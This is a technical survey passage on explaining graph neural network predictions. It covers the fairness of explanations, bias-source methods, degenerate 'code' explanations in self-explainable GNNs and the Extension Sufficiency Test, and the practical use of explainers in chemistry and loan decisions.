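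Popoola and Sheppard say the fairness of GNN explanations is understudied compared with that of GNN predictions. They list as open questions whether explainers such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer work equally well for different demographic groups, and whether the subgraphs they select are equally faithful for minorities. They also ask whether explanations that recommend changes, such as how to get a loan next time, require more of some groups than of others. They say nobody has systematically studied the fairness of GraphLIME's explanations. That seems right about explanation quality across groups, though the 2022 study did measure GraphLIME's two mismatches.

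There is reason to expect explanation quality to differ between groups, because the number of links per person varies widely in all three real datasets with sensitive attributes. GraphMASK and PGExplainer were particularly unfaithful on Citeseer, where nodes have few links and a 25% cut-off may keep only one. If the women in the bank's graph had fewer links than the men, their explanations could also be less faithful. Researchers could check this without a new method by reporting existing scores separately for each group, along with the number of links per person.

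Popoola and Sheppard also propose a general standard. For people who are alike in every respect relevant to the task, the distribution of explanations should not depend on the protected attribute:

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b).

E(X) is the explanation, X_rel contains the relevant features, and a and b are two groups. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their group. Both get the loan, but the model weighs debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other.

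This standard conflicts with the 2022 definition when the model is biased. If the bank's GNN penalises women, a faithful explainer should give different explanations for a man and a woman with the same finances. Popoola and Sheppard would call that difference unfair, whereas Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju would say the explainer had worked. Both standards can be reasonable, because the first applies to the whole decision process and the second only to the explainer. But a bank that aimed for equal explanations could get them by choosing an explainer that hides the model's bias.

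### Methods that look for the source of a bias

Some methods try to explain the bias itself. *On Structural Explanation of Bias in Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced REFEREE, which searches for the links that make a prediction more or less biased. For the applicant the bank refused, REFEREE tries to find which of her links made her prediction add to the difference between men and women, whereas an ordinary explainer tries to find why she was refused.

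It first needs a measure of bias for one person, because a statistical parity gap describes only groups. Dong and colleagues compare the two groups' predicted probabilities using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move one group's probabilities to match the other's. They define the bias of person i as

B_i = D − D_min(i).

D is the current distance between the groups, and D_min(i) is the smallest distance achievable by changing only person i's probabilities. Both distances are based on probabilities because converting probabilities into decisions can lose information about bias. For example, a GNN that lowers women's predicted probability of approval from 70% to 55% still approves them all at a threshold of 50%.

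Suppose the bank has four customers. The two men have approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the two women have 0.6 and 0.2. Matching the men's higher probability with the women's higher one, and the lower with the lower, gives differences of 0.3 and 0.5. D is their average, 0.4.

| Customer | Probability of approval | Smallest achievable distance | Bias B_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
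| Second man | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| First woman | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Second woman | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Raising the second woman's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 would reduce the distance to 0.05, so her bias is 0.35. The first man has the same bias because lowering his probability to 0.2 would reduce the distance by the same amount. B_i therefore measures how much someone's prediction contributes to the gap between groups, not whether the GNN treated that person unfairly. If the second woman has no income, her low probability may be justified, but she still ties for the highest score.

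With this measure, REFEREE trains two explainers. The bias explainer looks for links that account for as much of the person's bias as possible, and the fairness explainer looks for links that reduce it the most. Two are necessary because the links that the bias explainer ranks last may be irrelevant to the prediction rather than make it fairer. REFEREE trains both explainers together and encourages them to select different links. It also requires each selection to stay faithful to the GNN's original prediction, because otherwise the explainers could pick links that produce a bias the GNN doesn't normally show. Either explainer can build on an existing method that selects links.

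Dong and colleagues report that REFEREE outperformed alternatives on several real networks. A bank could use its output to investigate particular links, for instance if the applicant's connections to a group of low-scoring women were lowering her probability. A test that changed only her own gender would miss this kind of bias.

Popoola and Sheppard describe two related methods. BIND estimates how a GNN's fairness would change if a particular person were removed from its training data, without retraining the GNN for each person. GNNUERS searches a recommender system for a small set of links between users and items whose removal would make recommendation quality more equal between groups. In the bank's case, BIND might reveal that a few old loan files had biased the GNN against women. A mask over the applicant's own links could not show this.

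These methods complement ordinary explanations but don't make them more trustworthy. REFEREE's explanations consist only of links, so if the GNN penalises the applicant directly for the gender in her file, REFEREE cannot mark that feature as the cause.

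## Do networks that explain themselves avoid these failures?

A self-explainable GNN, which predicts from a subgraph that it has selected itself, has two parts that learn together. An extractor reads the whole graph, gives every node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1, and selects a subgraph, usually by keeping the scores above a cut-off. A classifier then predicts from that subgraph:

prediction = g(e(G)).

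The extractor e selects part of the graph G, and the classifier g uses only that part to make its prediction. If the bank used such a network and the extractor passed on 10 of the applicant's 40 links, the classifier couldn't use the other 30. The explanation therefore seems faithful by construction.

But the prediction depends on both parts, and the extractor receives all 40 links, so the 30 it left out may have determined which 10 it selected.

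Many implementations also give the classifier more than the explanation contains, because they multiply nodes or edges by their scores instead of removing the low-scoring ones. A node that scores 0.85 reaches the classifier at 85% strength, even if a cut-off of 0.9 excludes it from the explanation.

### Early comparisons with random subgraphs

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested four self-explaining networks on two sets of molecules and two sets of artificial graphs. GISST scores edges and features, with a penalty that keeps the selection small. The other three, ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN, compare a graph with prototypes (typical examples learned in training) and return the parts that match best. For each explanation, the researchers drew a random subgraph of the same size.

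The comparison excludes ProtGNN's faithfulness scores on the artificial graphs, where it predicted badly, which leaves 14 combinations of network and dataset. Random subgraphs were at least as faithful as the networks' explanations in five of the 14 when measured with GraphXAI's unfaithfulness formula. They did at least as well in seven when measured with Fid+, which estimates necessity.

The same network could explain itself more faithfully on one dataset than on another. On molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain, the explanations from one version of PIGNN had an unfaithfulness of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for random subgraphs. On graphs containing either a house-shaped subgraph or a five-node cycle, they scored 0.50, compared with 0.42 for random subgraphs. The network classified all of these graphs correctly, but deleting its explanation made the answer wrong for only 1% of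 them, compared with 50% when a random subgraph was deleted.

Christiansen and colleagues suggest that prototype networks may be faithful to their prototypes but lose that faithfulness when they translate a prototype into particular nodes and edges. They call their results preliminary. The results provide little evidence about the extractor-and-classifier design, because only GISST resembles it. GISST had lower unfaithfulness than random subgraphs on three of the four datasets, but the difference was only 0.02 on two of those three.

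### What the training rewards

Extractors and classifiers usually learn by minimising the classification error plus a penalty on the explanation's size or information content. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove that this loss is lowest exactly when the explanation is the smallest subgraph with the same label as the whole graph. They call this a trivial explanation. Their proof assumes that the network is always right, that the extractor's scores are all-or-nothing, and that the classifier would label any graph correctly.

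For a task such as detecting boron, a trivial explanation is ideal, because it consists of one boron atom and adding back the rest of the molecule can't change the answer. The same holds whenever a positive label means that the graph contains a certain pattern.

Trivial explanations are less useful for other rules. Suppose one GNN checks whether a graph has any edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. If a graph passes both checks, a single edge is a trivial explanation for either GNN, so it can't show which rule the GNN applied. A graph with three nodes, only two of them linked, fails the second check because of the unlinked node. But any one of the three nodes, taken alone, also fails the check, so all three count as equally good explanations.

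A trivial explanation can also be unnecessary for the prediction. If a graph has 20 edges, deleting the marked one leaves 19, and the first GNN makes the same prediction.

### An explanation that works as a code

The proof about trivial explanations assumes a classifier that labels every subgraph correctly. In practice the extractor and classifier learn together, so they can end up with a code that works only between the two. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with artificial graphs of red and blue nodes. Each graph also contains one green node and one violet node, neither linked to any other node. The label is positive if blue nodes outnumber red ones and negative otherwise.

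A network can classify all these graphs correctly as follows:

1. The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. If there are more blue ones, it selects the violet node; otherwise it selects the green one.
2. The classifier answers "positive" when it receives the violet node and "negative" when it receives the green one.

For a graph with 30 blue and 20 red nodes, the explanation is the violet node and the answer is "positive", which is correct. But every graph has a violet node, so its presence doesn't depend on the label. The network must have used the red and blue nodes, and none of them appear in the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate. Another network could use the opposite code, with green for positive and violet for negative, and be just as accurate, so the violet node would explain opposite answers in the two networks.

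They point out that the problem also affects predictions about single nodes. Suppose every customer in the bank's graph has a link to the bank's fee account and another to its savings account. An extractor could count the applicant's neighbours who had defaulted, then select the fee account link for a refusal and the savings account link for an approval. The refusal letter would then give as the reason a link that every customer has. Developers can also produce such explanations on purpose, to hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute.

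### Why the code can have the lowest loss

The theorem behind the example has four conditions:

- The graph fully determines its label.
- Every graph contains the same set of single nodes, one for each class, such as the green and violet nodes. The paper calls this an anchor set.
- The extractor uses only two scores, one for relevant nodes and one for irrelevant nodes.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

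A network can then select only anchor nodes and still achieve the lowest possible expected loss. The proof covers five designs. GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin limit the information in the explanation, SMGNN limits its size, and CAL tries to separate causes from misleading correlations.

GSAT's loss shows why the code does so well. An irrelevant node gets a baseline score r and adds nothing to the loss, while a relevant node gets a score of 1 and adds λ × ln(1/r), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the coloured graphs, the researchers used r = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, so each selected node adds about 0.12. An explanation with all 30 blue nodes would add 3.6, but the violet node alone adds 0.12. Both allow perfect predictions, so the loss is lower with the violet node. CAL doesn't penalise size, so for CAL the code only ties with a more informative explanation.

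The theorem shows that a degenerate solution can be optimal, but not that training will find it. For example, a single blue node would incur no larger a penalty than the violet one and could serve as a code just as well.

Real graphs may not share an exact set of nodes, but a second theorem relaxes that condition. The code can be small subgraphs that vary from graph to graph, as long as each class has its own subgraphs and every graph contains one for its class. If these subgraphs are no larger than the true explanation, they give a loss no higher than the true explanation does. Common atoms in molecules or punctuation in sentences could therefore serve the same purpose as the green and violet nodes.

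### Why the usual scores miss it

Suppose a graph has more red nodes than blue ones, so that the explanation is the green node. Fid− gives the network only that node. Having no red or blue nodes counts as a tie, so the answer is still "negative" and the explanation appears sufficient. Fid+ removes the green node. Without this code, the classifier's prediction becomes uncertain, so the explanation also appears necessary. Combining sufficiency and necessity therefore doesn't help.

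Scores that delete only edges, such as robust Fid−, can't detect the code either, because deleting edges doesn't change the numbers of red and blue nodes. Replacing the complement with one from another graph hardly helped, because Azzolin and colleagues chose a graph with the same label, so the same colour stayed in the majority.

Their own score, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), removes nodes and edges together:

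EST(R, G) = max d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′))), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G.

R is the explanation, G′ is any graph that contains R and lies within G, and d measures how far the prediction moves. In practice, the test works like this:

1. Keep every node in the explanation, and drop each other node with 50% probability.
2. Drop each remaining edge outside the explanation with 50% probability.
3. Run the extractor and the classifier on the reduced graph.
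4. Repeat this 50 times and keep the largest change in the prediction.

Running the extractor again matters because the hidden counting happens there. Using the largest change instead of the average prevents many harmless deletions from masking one that changes the answer. To compare scores, the researchers reject an explanation if any of the 50 trials changes the predicted class or makes the prediction highly uncertain.

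In the graph with 30 blue and 20 red nodes, about one random reduction in ten leaves at least as many red nodes as blue, so fifty trials will almost certainly produce a change. With 60 blue and 20 red nodes, fewer than one reduction in 100,000 does so, and the test will probably miss the code. A complete search would always find it, because it would include a graph with the violet node and no blue nodes, but with 50 removable nodes it would have to cover more than a quadrillion subsets.

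### EST against the older scores

Azzolin and colleagues tested the scores on networks whose explanations were known to be degenerate. These were the green or violet node in the coloured graphs, background pixels in images of digits, carbon or hydrogen atoms in MUTAG, and a comma or full stop in sentences labelled by sentiment. They also tested networks whose explanations contained everything needed for the answer, such as all the blue nodes in a positive graph. A good score should reject nearly all the degenerate explanations and almost none of the complete ones.

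The table gives the percentage of GSAT's explanations that each score rejected. A dash means that the paper doesn't report a result.

| Score | Degenerate: colours | Digits | Molecules | Sentences | Sufficient: colours | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| Robust Fid− | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 | 0 | 15 |
| Sufficiency with swaps | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 | 78 | 35 |
| Fid+ | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 | – | – |
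| Robust Fid+ | – | 61 | 61 | – | – | – |
| Corrected necessity | – | 44 | 53 | – | – | – |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 50 | 95 | 68 | 37 | 13 | 7 |
| EST | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 | 1 | 5 |

Counterfactual fidelity adds noise to the relevance scores and checks whether the classifier's output changes. On the coloured graphs, it did about as well as EST on GSAT's explanations, but it rejected only 5% of SMGNN's degenerate explanations, while EST rejected 48%. The sufficiency score with swaps rejected 99% of the degenerate explanations for molecules, but it also rejected 78% of the sufficient explanations on the coloured graphs.

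The figures for robust Fid− may not apply to the original score. Zheng and colleagues deleted each unmarked edge with 10% probability, but the 2026 paper reports a probability of 90%. If that is accurate, the 2026 version removes far more edges and should reject more explanations.

EST had the best overall record, but it still passed about half of the degenerate explanations on the coloured graphs, probably because random deletion rarely changes the majority colour when one colour has a large lead. With up to 1,000 trials instead of 50, EST's rejection rate for GSAT rose to about 65%. The other scores either didn't benefit from more trials or levelled off at around 17%.

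More trials can only raise the rejection rate, so an EST result is hard to interpret without knowing the number of trials. More trials can also produce more false alarms, because some of the reduced graphs will be out-of-distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because an auditor without access to the model or its data can't tell which graphs those are. They would rather reject some faithful explanations than approve misleading ones.

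EST also can't detect redundancy, because it never removes anything inside the explanation. An explanation that contains the relevant nodes and 50 irrelevant ones can pass. The whole graph always passes as an explanation, as it does with the fidelity scores.

### Networks trained in the ordinary way

Degenerate explanations also appeared in networks that nobody had manipulated. Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR with their normal losses, choosing settings that encouraged short explanations. The theorem doesn't cover DIR because DIR always selects a fixed share of the nodes, which the researchers set at 1% or 10%. The table gives percentages and leaves out DIR's results on digits and molecules, where it didn't learn the task.

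| Data | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | By Fid− | By robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| Digits (MNISTsp) | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
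| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

The coloured graphs give the clearest evidence of a code. With a 1% limit, DIR could select only about one node per graph, but it was still 98% accurate. One node can't show which colour is more common unless the extractor chose it after comparing the colours. In one training run, DIR mostly selected the violet node for negative graphs and a single blue node for positive ones. EST rejected 47% of that run's explanations, while Fid− rejected none.

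GSAT's explanations for these graphs look more reasonable. In one run, it selected roughly one red node for negative graphs and one blue node for positive ones. A user might conclude that a single blue node makes a graph positive, even though the network had to compare all the red and blue nodes.

On the digits, GSAT selected the whole digit and some background, while SMGNN selected mostly background. GSAT's relevance scores identified the digit's pixels with an AUROC of 0.83, and SMGNN's with 0.43, slightly worse than chance. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers made SMGNN's size penalty 100 times stronger than in their standard setup and left GSAT's settings unchanged. SMGNN's relevance scores were also sometimes so low that no node reached the cut-off of 0.5, so the researchers rescaled the scores in each graph to run from 0 to 1, which can turn tiny differences into an apparent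 preference for some pixels. The 99.5% shows what can happen when the size penalty is extreme, but SMGNN may do much better with ordinary settings.

The cut-off also matters for GSAT's explanations of molecules, which include only atoms that score above 0.9. In several of the paper's examples, nearly all the other atoms scored about 0.85, so the classifier still received them at about 85% strength. EST was right to reject these explanations because they left out much of what the classifier used, but the cause may be the cut-off rather than a code. With a cut-off of 0.8, the explanations would pass, but they would include almost the whole molecule and be useless to a chemist.

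GSAT got its 0% on the sentences by giving nearly every word a score close to 1, so its explanation was the whole sentence. SMGNN's 4.3% is more meaningful because SMGNN selected a few words, often emotional ones such as "worst" and "poorly". DIR selected the comma and full stop for negative sentences. Of three such examples in the paper, EST rejected two and the older scores rejected none.

### Explanations that change when fed back

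If an explanation contains everything the network needs, running the network on the explanation alone should produce the same explanation. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, study networks that fail this check. Such a network might mark ten of the applicant's links the first time, then drop two of them and add a new one when it runs again on her graph with the other links faded. The researchers measure the difference between the two masks, for instance by the average change in an edge's score.

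The change happens because the extractor calculates an edge's score from its two nodes' numbers after message passing. In the three-customer example, fading the link between Ben and Clara changes Ben's numbers. The score of his link with Anna can then change, although nobody has altered that link.

On artificial graphs with planted shapes, the edges in the shapes kept nearly the same scores in both passes, while the scores of some other edges changed a lot. Tai and colleagues propose that the network learns a stable signal for some edges, which marks them as important or unimportant regardless of what surrounds them. The remaining edges have no such signal, so their scores depend on their surroundings.

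They tested this idea by comparing the change in each edge's score with the average change among neighbouring edges. With a weak size penalty on SMGNN, the two changes were more closely related for unimportant edges than for important ones. As the penalty grew, the important edges also became sensitive to their surroundings. At the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 81%, from at least 95% under weaker penalties. These results fit the hypothesis, but neighbouring edges share a node, so their scores might move together for other reasons.

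The proposed remedy, Self-Denoising, runs the network twice and lowers the scores of edges that changed:

new score = max(0, (1 − η × change) × first score).

η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78, while another scores 0.90 and then 0.40. With η = 1, the stable edge gets 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.78 and the unstable one gets 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, so their order reverses. Any η above about 0.23 would reverse it.

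Tai and colleagues tried this on GAT (which scores edges by attention weights), CAL, SMGNN and GSAT, with four datasets each. Agreement with the known explanations improved in all 16 cases, but often only slightly. On benzene, AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.874 for GAT and from 0.907 to 0.922 for GSAT. Results for Fid− were mixed, improving for GAT on benzene but getting worse on mutagenic molecules, from 0.4% to 1.2%. The second pass added 4–6% to the computation, while an earlier method from the same group, which compares explanations from five separately trained networks, adds about 400%.

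If the scores are corrected after the classifier has made its prediction, it must predict again from the corrected scores so that the explanation is still the input it used. Predicting again changed accuracy little in most cases. Training the classifier for ten more rounds on the corrected explanations raised accuracy, for example from 91.9% to 99.8% for CAL on one artificial dataset, though some of that gain could come from the extra training.

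Self-consistency doesn't rule out a code either. If the network for coloured graphs receives only the green node, it finds no red or blue nodes and selects the green node again. The explanation is self-consistent, but it doesn't show that the network compared the red and blue nodes.

### A separate channel for simple rules

No small subgraph can properly explain a prediction that depends on whether a graph has more red or blue nodes. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* therefore proposes a dual-channel GNN, which combines an ordinary self-explainable GNN with a simple model that ignores the links. In the experiments, the simple model totals each feature over all the nodes and takes a weighted sum of the totals, using learned weights. For a graph with 30 blue and 20 red nodes, weights of 1 for blue and −1 for red give 10, which is positive because blue is more common. A person can read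 this rule directly from the weights.

A small network combines the two channels and learns how much to use each. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues tested which channels it relied on in three artificial tasks by switching them off one at a time. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the version built on SMGNN. A dash means the paper doesn't report a result.

| Task | SMGNN alone | Dual-channel | Without subgraph channel | Without rule channel |
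|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is more common? | 99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| Is there a cycle, and are there at least two red nodes? | 95 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Which shape does the graph contain? | 93 | 93 | 34 | 93 |

The network used its rule channel to count colours, its subgraph channel to recognise shapes, and both for the mixed task. There, the rule channel learned to respond to two or more red nodes, so the subgraph channel had to detect the cycle.

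The separate rule also improved accuracy in the first two tasks on graphs that were larger or structured differently. In the mixed task, SMGNN alone scored 55% and 75% on two sets of such graphs, while the dual-channel version scored 93% and 98%. Results were mixed in the shape task, where accuracy rose from 65% to 82% on one unfamiliar set but fell from 62% to 43% on another.

On five real datasets, adding the second channel changed performance by at most about two percentage points. The rule alone was often enough for AIDS, a set of molecules that a GNN can classify just by counting atoms, and for sentences labelled by sentiment. In these cases a subgraph would have been the wrong kind of explanation.

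The dual-channel design gives a network a readable way to express a count, but it doesn't prevent the extractor and classifier from using a code. The rule channel is also too simple for many tasks. On MUTAG, every dual-channel network relied on the subgraph channel alone. That channel is an ordinary self-explainable GNN, and explanations from such GNNs mostly failed EST on MUTAG.

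## What can these explanations be relied on for?

An explanation with some of the faults described so far can still be useful, depending on how someone uses it and whether a later check would expose a mistake. A developer who acts on a misleading explanation loses an afternoon, whereas an applicant who does so may lose a year.

### Finding faults in a model

When a GNN predicts toxicity suspiciously well, its developer may want to know whether it relies on a quirk of the data. Unfaithfulness matters most here, especially if the explanation omits the quirk, because she then has no reason to look for it. If the explanation marks the wrong atoms, she can find the error by changing those atoms and seeing that the prediction stays the same. Instability is less of a problem, because she can run the explainer twenty times and investigate whatever keeps coming back.

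An explanation can only help a user if it depends on what the model has learned. Proszewska and Siddharth include a test of this in AIM, the evaluation framework they published in May 2026. Of AIM's ten measures, two compare explanations with known answers, five test explanations of single predictions for sufficiency, necessity and stability, and three examine the general patterns that a network has learned.

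The measures of general patterns apply to networks that store their patterns in a readable form, such as ProtGNN, which stores prototypes, and graph kernel networks. A graph kernel network learns small graphs called filters and bases its predictions on how similar each neighbourhood of the input is to each filter. AIM scrambles the filters, for instance by giving each of their nodes random features with 50% probability, then explains the same predictions again. If the network relies on its filters and the explainer reflects this, the explanations should change.

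They often changed little in Proszewska and Siddharth's case study, which tested two kernel networks (KerGNN and GKNN), ProtGNN and two ordinary GNNs on six datasets. The researchers suggest that the networks may not use their learned patterns as effectively as intended. The explainer could also be at fault, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Networks designed to be interpretable didn't reliably produce better explanations either. On artificial graphs with planted shapes, the Jaccard overlap between explanation and shape was 0.51 for GIN, an ordinary GNN, compared with 0.49 for GKNN and 0.33 for both KerGNN and ProtGNN. Proszewska and Siddharth used these results to design a new kernel network, XGKN, which scored 0.50 on the same graphs and 0.31 on a harder set where KerGNN had scored 0.10. These are best-case figures, because Proszewska and Siddharth chose the cut-off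 that gave the highest accuracy in each experiment, which a developer who doesn't know the right answer can't do. On the harder set, moving XGKN's cut-off by 0.1 in either direction reduced its score to about 0.2.

AIM's necessity measure also needs a random baseline. It removes the whole explanation, then removes each remaining node with 50% probability. Suppose a GNN detects boron, a molecule has one boron atom, and the explanation consists of an irrelevant carbon atom. About half the trials delete the boron atom by chance and change the prediction, so this useless explanation gets a necessity of about 0.5.

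### Proposing substructures for laboratory tests

A chemist uses a GNN only to learn which part of a molecule makes it active. Unfaithfulness matters most for her too, but the serious mistake is marking a fragment without good reason, because she may spend weeks making and testing molecules that contain it.

In one documented example, Wong, Omori and colleagues use a GNN package called Chemprop to search for new antibiotics (*An explainable deep learning platform for molecular discovery*, 2025). In their largest search, they trained GNNs on 39,312 compounds, 512 of them active, and scored about 12 million others. Of these, 3,646 had high predicted antibiotic activity and low predicted toxicity to human cells, and 1,261 of those were also structurally new and free of problematic fragments. In the laboratory, they tested 241 compounds with high predicted activity and 30 with low predicted activity.

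To explain a high score, a search algorithm deletes bonds and rings from the compound step by step. It looks for a small, connected fragment that still scores above a threshold when it is the GNN's only input. Wong and colleagues call this fragment a rationale.

Every rationale passes a sufficiency test by construction, because the search selects fragments that score well on their own. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, since the fragments are out-of-distribution and a search through many of them can find one that scores well by accident. The search also involves chance, so otherwise similar rationales can differ by an atom or two. Wong and colleagues address this by extracting the core that similar rationales share.

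Some rationales agree with known chemistry. The rationale for amoxicillin overlaps with its β-lactam ring, and the one for cefmenoxime overlaps with its cephalosporin core. Chemists already knew that these structures were responsible for antibacterial activity. The overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the GNN relied on those rings.

Laboratory tests are the strongest check, though they test the compounds rather than the explanations. Wong and colleagues advise testing every prediction, because typically more than half of the predicted antibiotics are inactive. If a compound stops bacteria from growing, the prediction was right, but the marked fragment may not be the cause. To test the fragment, a chemist would have to compare similar compounds with and without it.

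A successful discovery doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to it. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, credits the extracted substructures with leading to a new class of antibiotics that worked in infected mice. The explanations may well have helped, but the laboratory that found the new class had already used Chemprop to discover another antibiotic, halicin, which it reported in 2020 without such an explanation.

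An imperfect explanation can still be useful if it suggests a good experiment, but the experiment has to include a comparison. Suppose a chemist tests 50 high-scoring compounds that contain a fragment marked by the explainer and 50 equally high-scoring ones that don't. If 20 compounds with the fragment are active and only 8 without it are, the fragment was worth following, however the explainer arrived at it. If 20 with the fragment and 19 without it are active, the explanations added little or nothing, even though the chemist has found 39 active compounds.

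Experiments also reveal errors only in explanations that someone acts on. If an explainer misses an important fragment, nobody makes the molecules that would reveal the omission. Outside the laboratory, there is often no experiment to test the explanation.

### A benchmark with advice for practitioners

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, July 2026) offers guidelines for organisations that want to use explainers in production. Several of the researchers work for the Italian banking group Intesa Sanpaolo. Their benchmark covers networks of research papers, software developers and films, as well as two artificial datasets. Each dataset has one task about nodes and one about links. The researchers trained two types of GNN (GCN and GAT) and generated about two million explanations. The benchmark includes no loan data and no fairness measure.

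They accepted only explainers that score both features and links, handle every task, and have an open-source licence. These criteria excluded PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GraphLIME. Six of the eight that remained have appeared in earlier sections. The other two are Input×Gradient, which multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

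Besides running time and stability, the benchmark measures two properties that depend on the order in which an explanation ranks links or features:

- Effective compactness is the number of changes, made in that order, that it takes to alter the prediction. The count stops at 100. A change means removing a link or replacing a feature's value with that of a typical example from another class.
- Pertinence is the share of these steps at which the explanation's order has lowered the GNN's output further than a random order has. Chance is about 0.5.

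Suppose removing the applicant's links in the explainer's order lowers her probability of being a "bad risk" to 80%, 65%, 55%, 52% and finally 45%, while a random order gives 88%, 75%, 60%, 50% and 48%. The explainer's order takes five removals to change the decision, so its effective compactness is 5. It gives a lower probability than the random order at four of the five steps, so its pertinence in this comparison is 0.8, regardless of how much lower the probability is at each step.

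The table gives the results for classifying nodes. Higher is better for pertinence, and lower is better for the number of changes.

| Explainer | Pertinence: features | Links | Changes needed: features | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
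| Plain gradients | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| GraphMASK | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

Nerini and colleagues compare the methods using Pareto fronts. A method is on the Pareto front for two measures if no other method does at least as well on both and better on one. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients dominate the others on pertinence and compactness in most tasks. When running time replaces compactness, LRP and plain gradients are also on the front because they are fast.

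GNNExplainer's 0.54 for links is close to chance, which fits its earlier ties with random links. GraphMASK scored 0.43, but it isn't necessarily worse than chance, because the benchmark counts ties as losses. The link-removal results also don't clearly separate most of the methods, since seven of the eight needed between 37 and 43 removals on average, with standard deviations of more than 20.

The guidelines recommend Input×Gradient as the default for most tasks. Integrated Gradients performs about as well but takes 0.3 to 1.3 seconds per explanation, compared with less than 0.03 seconds for Input×Gradient. Nerini and colleagues advise against GraphMASK, although it had the best faithfulness score on the 2022 credit card data. They tell users to check pertinence and compactness on at least 200 cases from their own data before putting an explainer into production, and again when they retrain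 the model.

They also propose minimum standards, including a pertinence of at least 0.6, a stability of at least 0.8 and, for predictions about nodes, an effective compactness of at most 10% of the features. Even a random explanation can meet the compactness standard. In the network of research papers, 10% of the 1,433 features is 143, but the measure counts at most 100.

The stability standard is misleading in a different way. It compares the raw scores from two runs on the same input, so deterministic methods always get 1.00, even if a clerk's small correction would change their explanations completely. GNNExplainer scored 0.96 for links in node classification, and the guidelines consider anything from 0.95 upwards suitable for regulatory reporting. But imagine an explainer that gives each of the applicant's 40 links a score of 0.5 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. Its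 stability would also be about 0.96, although chance alone would determine its ten highest-scoring links. (The guidelines themselves warn that GNNExplainer may be too unstable for regulatory purposes, which contradicts their own threshold.)

AIM leads to different advice on several points:

- Nerini and colleagues reward explanations that alter the prediction with few changes. Proszewska and Siddharth deliberately don't score brevity, because a short explanation may omit important features. A refusal letter has to be short, while a developer may prefer a long list to a missed fault.
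- Nerini and colleagues recommend one default explainer, while Proszewska and Siddharth choose one for each model. With GIN on planted shapes, Integrated Gradients was more accurate than GNNExplainer (0.50 against 0.25), but with ProtGNN on MUTAG it was less accurate (0.64 against 0.76). They didn't test Input×Gradient, which can't explain GKNN at all because GKNN has no usable gradients.
- Nerini and colleagues test stability only by running the explainer again on the same input. AIM also changes the input, but only outside the explanation, so it is less likely to penalise an explainer for following a real change in the GNN's reasoning.
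- Nerini and colleagues set pass marks. Proszewska and Siddharth use AIM to find particular weaknesses and don't combine its measures into an overall verdict.

A bank could reasonably use the benchmark to make a shortlist and AIM's tests to look for faults in the methods on it.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

An applicant refused by a bank wants to know what she would have to change, so the worst failure is to give her a reason that wasn't necessary for the decision. Instability is the next worst, because the bank can't advise her consistently if its reasons keep changing. She is also the only person likely to test the explanation, which may take her a year.

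Turning scores into sentences can add new errors. The software of Nerini and colleagues includes templates for this. One of their sample texts gives a high debt-to-income ratio as the main reason for a refusal, with an importance of 0.73, and adds that the debt level "exceeded thresholds". Importance scores contain no thresholds, so this statement can't come from the explanation. The benchmark doesn't test the templates.

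The bank can check a reason before sending the letter. If the explainer marks savings, an employee can raise the savings in the applicant's file by €5,000, update her links to similar applicants in the graph, and run the GNN again. If the decision changes, the letter can say so. If it doesn't, that increase alone isn't enough, however high the explainer ranks savings. The result holds only for the current model and graph, and the bank may have replaced both by the time she reapplies.

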